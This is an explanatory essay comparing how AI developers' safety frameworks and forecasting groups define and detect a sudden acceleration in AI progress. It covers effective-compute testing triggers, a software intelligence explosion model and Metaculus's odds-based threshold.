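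Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a significant acceleration. In 2025, the company referred instead to AI progress becoming substantially faster than its historical rate, without giving a number. The newer wording avoids false precision, but two people could apply it to the same record and reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

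### Testing after a set multiple of effective compute

Developers had earlier used effective compute in a simpler way, to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements after the main training, up from three months previously. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold increase in effective compute, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a sixfold increase.

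A fixed multiple makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows 12× a year, it quadruples in ln(4)/ln(12) of a year, or about 6.7 months. At twice that exponential rate (144× a year), it quadruples in about 3.3 months. A sudden gain would also trigger a test immediately, so the rule covered steps as well as accelerations. There was no need to distinguish the two, because a more capable model needs testing either way.

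The separate time limit was necessary because developers could not easily express later improvements as a multiple of compute. Anthropic also had trouble with a safety margin in its first policy, which required tests to give warning while a model would still need six times its effective compute to reach a dangerous level. After a year, the company admitted that one set of tests had not been designed to do this, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin. Predicting it requires knowing how an ability depends on compute, which is especially hard for abilities that appear abruptly.

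Anthropic currently publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If the rate of AI progress doubled, each regular report would have to cover twice as much progress.

### Feedback loops and surprised forecasters

Some definitions do not require any particular rate of progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines a software intelligence explosion as progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, with the amount of hardware held constant, after AI systems have taken over all AI research.

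Whether this happens depends on which of two effects is stronger. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. Suppose research effort has had to double every year to sustain this pace. Each doubling of efficiency then takes √2, or about 1.41, times as much effort as the one before. Once AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the available effort, which is then 2/1.41 ≈ 1.41 times what is needed to keep the old pace. If speed is proportional to effort, the next doubling takes 4.2 months instead of six, and the two after that take 3 and 2.1 months.

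If the research effort had instead needed to double every six months, the two effects would cancel out and progress would stay steady. Forethought concludes that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort has grown, which would make an explosion possible. It also argues that researchers could plausibly work around two obstacles, the limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. An explosion would not require any single improvement to be unusually large.

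Metaculus, a forecasting website, took almost the opposite approach and defined a discontinuity by how much it surprises people. Its question, which Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces, relies on an existing Metaculus forecast of whether machines would match human experts in physics, mathematics and computer science. A discontinuity occurs if the odds in that forecast, *p*/(1 − *p*), at least triple within two months in both the community's prediction and the website's own. Rises from 10% to 25% and from 60% to 81.8% both triple the odds.

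This definition doesn't require a capability scale, but it measures changes in belief, so experts could triple their odds by correcting an old misjudgment, without any new AI system. A large acceleration could also go unrecorded if people noticed it gradually. If the odds rose by a factor of 1.7 every two months, they would never triple within two months, but the forecast would rise from 1% to about 85% in two years.

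### Steps, narrow gains and early recognition

| Threshold | What counts | Over what period | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute | Effective compute, with performance judged by economic value | Six years' growth in two, before 2029 | An imagined expert panel |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective training compute of the most capable model | Two years' growth in one | Anthropic |
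| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI capabilities as a whole, with automation a plausible cause | Two years' progress in one, observed or expected | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Time taken by a generation's improvement | Several months at five times the 2024 pace | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress compared with historical rates | Not fixed | Google DeepMind |
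| Forethought | Accelerating progress with constant hardware | Not fixed | Nobody named |
| Metaculus | Odds that AI matches human experts | Any two months | Forecasters |

A long enough period makes it difficult for a single step to pass as an acceleration. If a threshold calls for *m* times the normal pace over *T* years, ordinary progress supplies *T* years' worth and a step has to supply the rest, which is

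(*m* − 1) · *T* years.

For METR's question, that is (3 − 1) × 2 = 4 years, or a gain of about 21,000× if effective compute normally grows 12× a year. No gain described so far comes close. At that rate, the Transformer's 77× gain equals about 1.7 years of progress. Anthropic's 2024 test requires only one year, or 12×, so the Transformer would have met it, while the tenfold gain from reasoning models would have fallen just short.

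Anthropic's current definition has no minimum duration for the faster progress. The requirement for three generations of models applies only to the baseline. The definition guards against counting a single jump by requiring that automation plausibly caused the doubling and that the trend seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's jump to human research, so that jump would not have qualified at any size. OpenAI's requirement that the pace last for several months also guards against counting a single jump, but without having to establish a cause.

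Narrow gains are harder to exclude. METR's imagined panel would ignore an improvement that nobody would pay for, but a large gain in programming alone could greatly raise a model's economic value. Anthropic doesn't list the tasks that make up overall capabilities or their weights, so the result depends on which benchmarks the company tracks. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing what to investigate, could have been slower. Under Forethought's definition, a gain confined to AI research would be enough to start the process, because AI research feeds back into better AI.

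A long period protects against steps but delays the warning. At exactly three times the old pace, progress would reach METR's threshold only on the last day of the two years, after six years' worth of progress at the old pace. At six times the old pace, it would reach the threshold after one year. Waiting for model scores adds further delay, because the research behind a model happens well before anyone can test the model. In its November filings, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterward.

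Allowing a company to act on its forecast removes this delay but makes its decision much harder to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much faster it expected progress to be, or by when. If its next few models improve at only 1.5 times the baseline rate, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or referred to later models.
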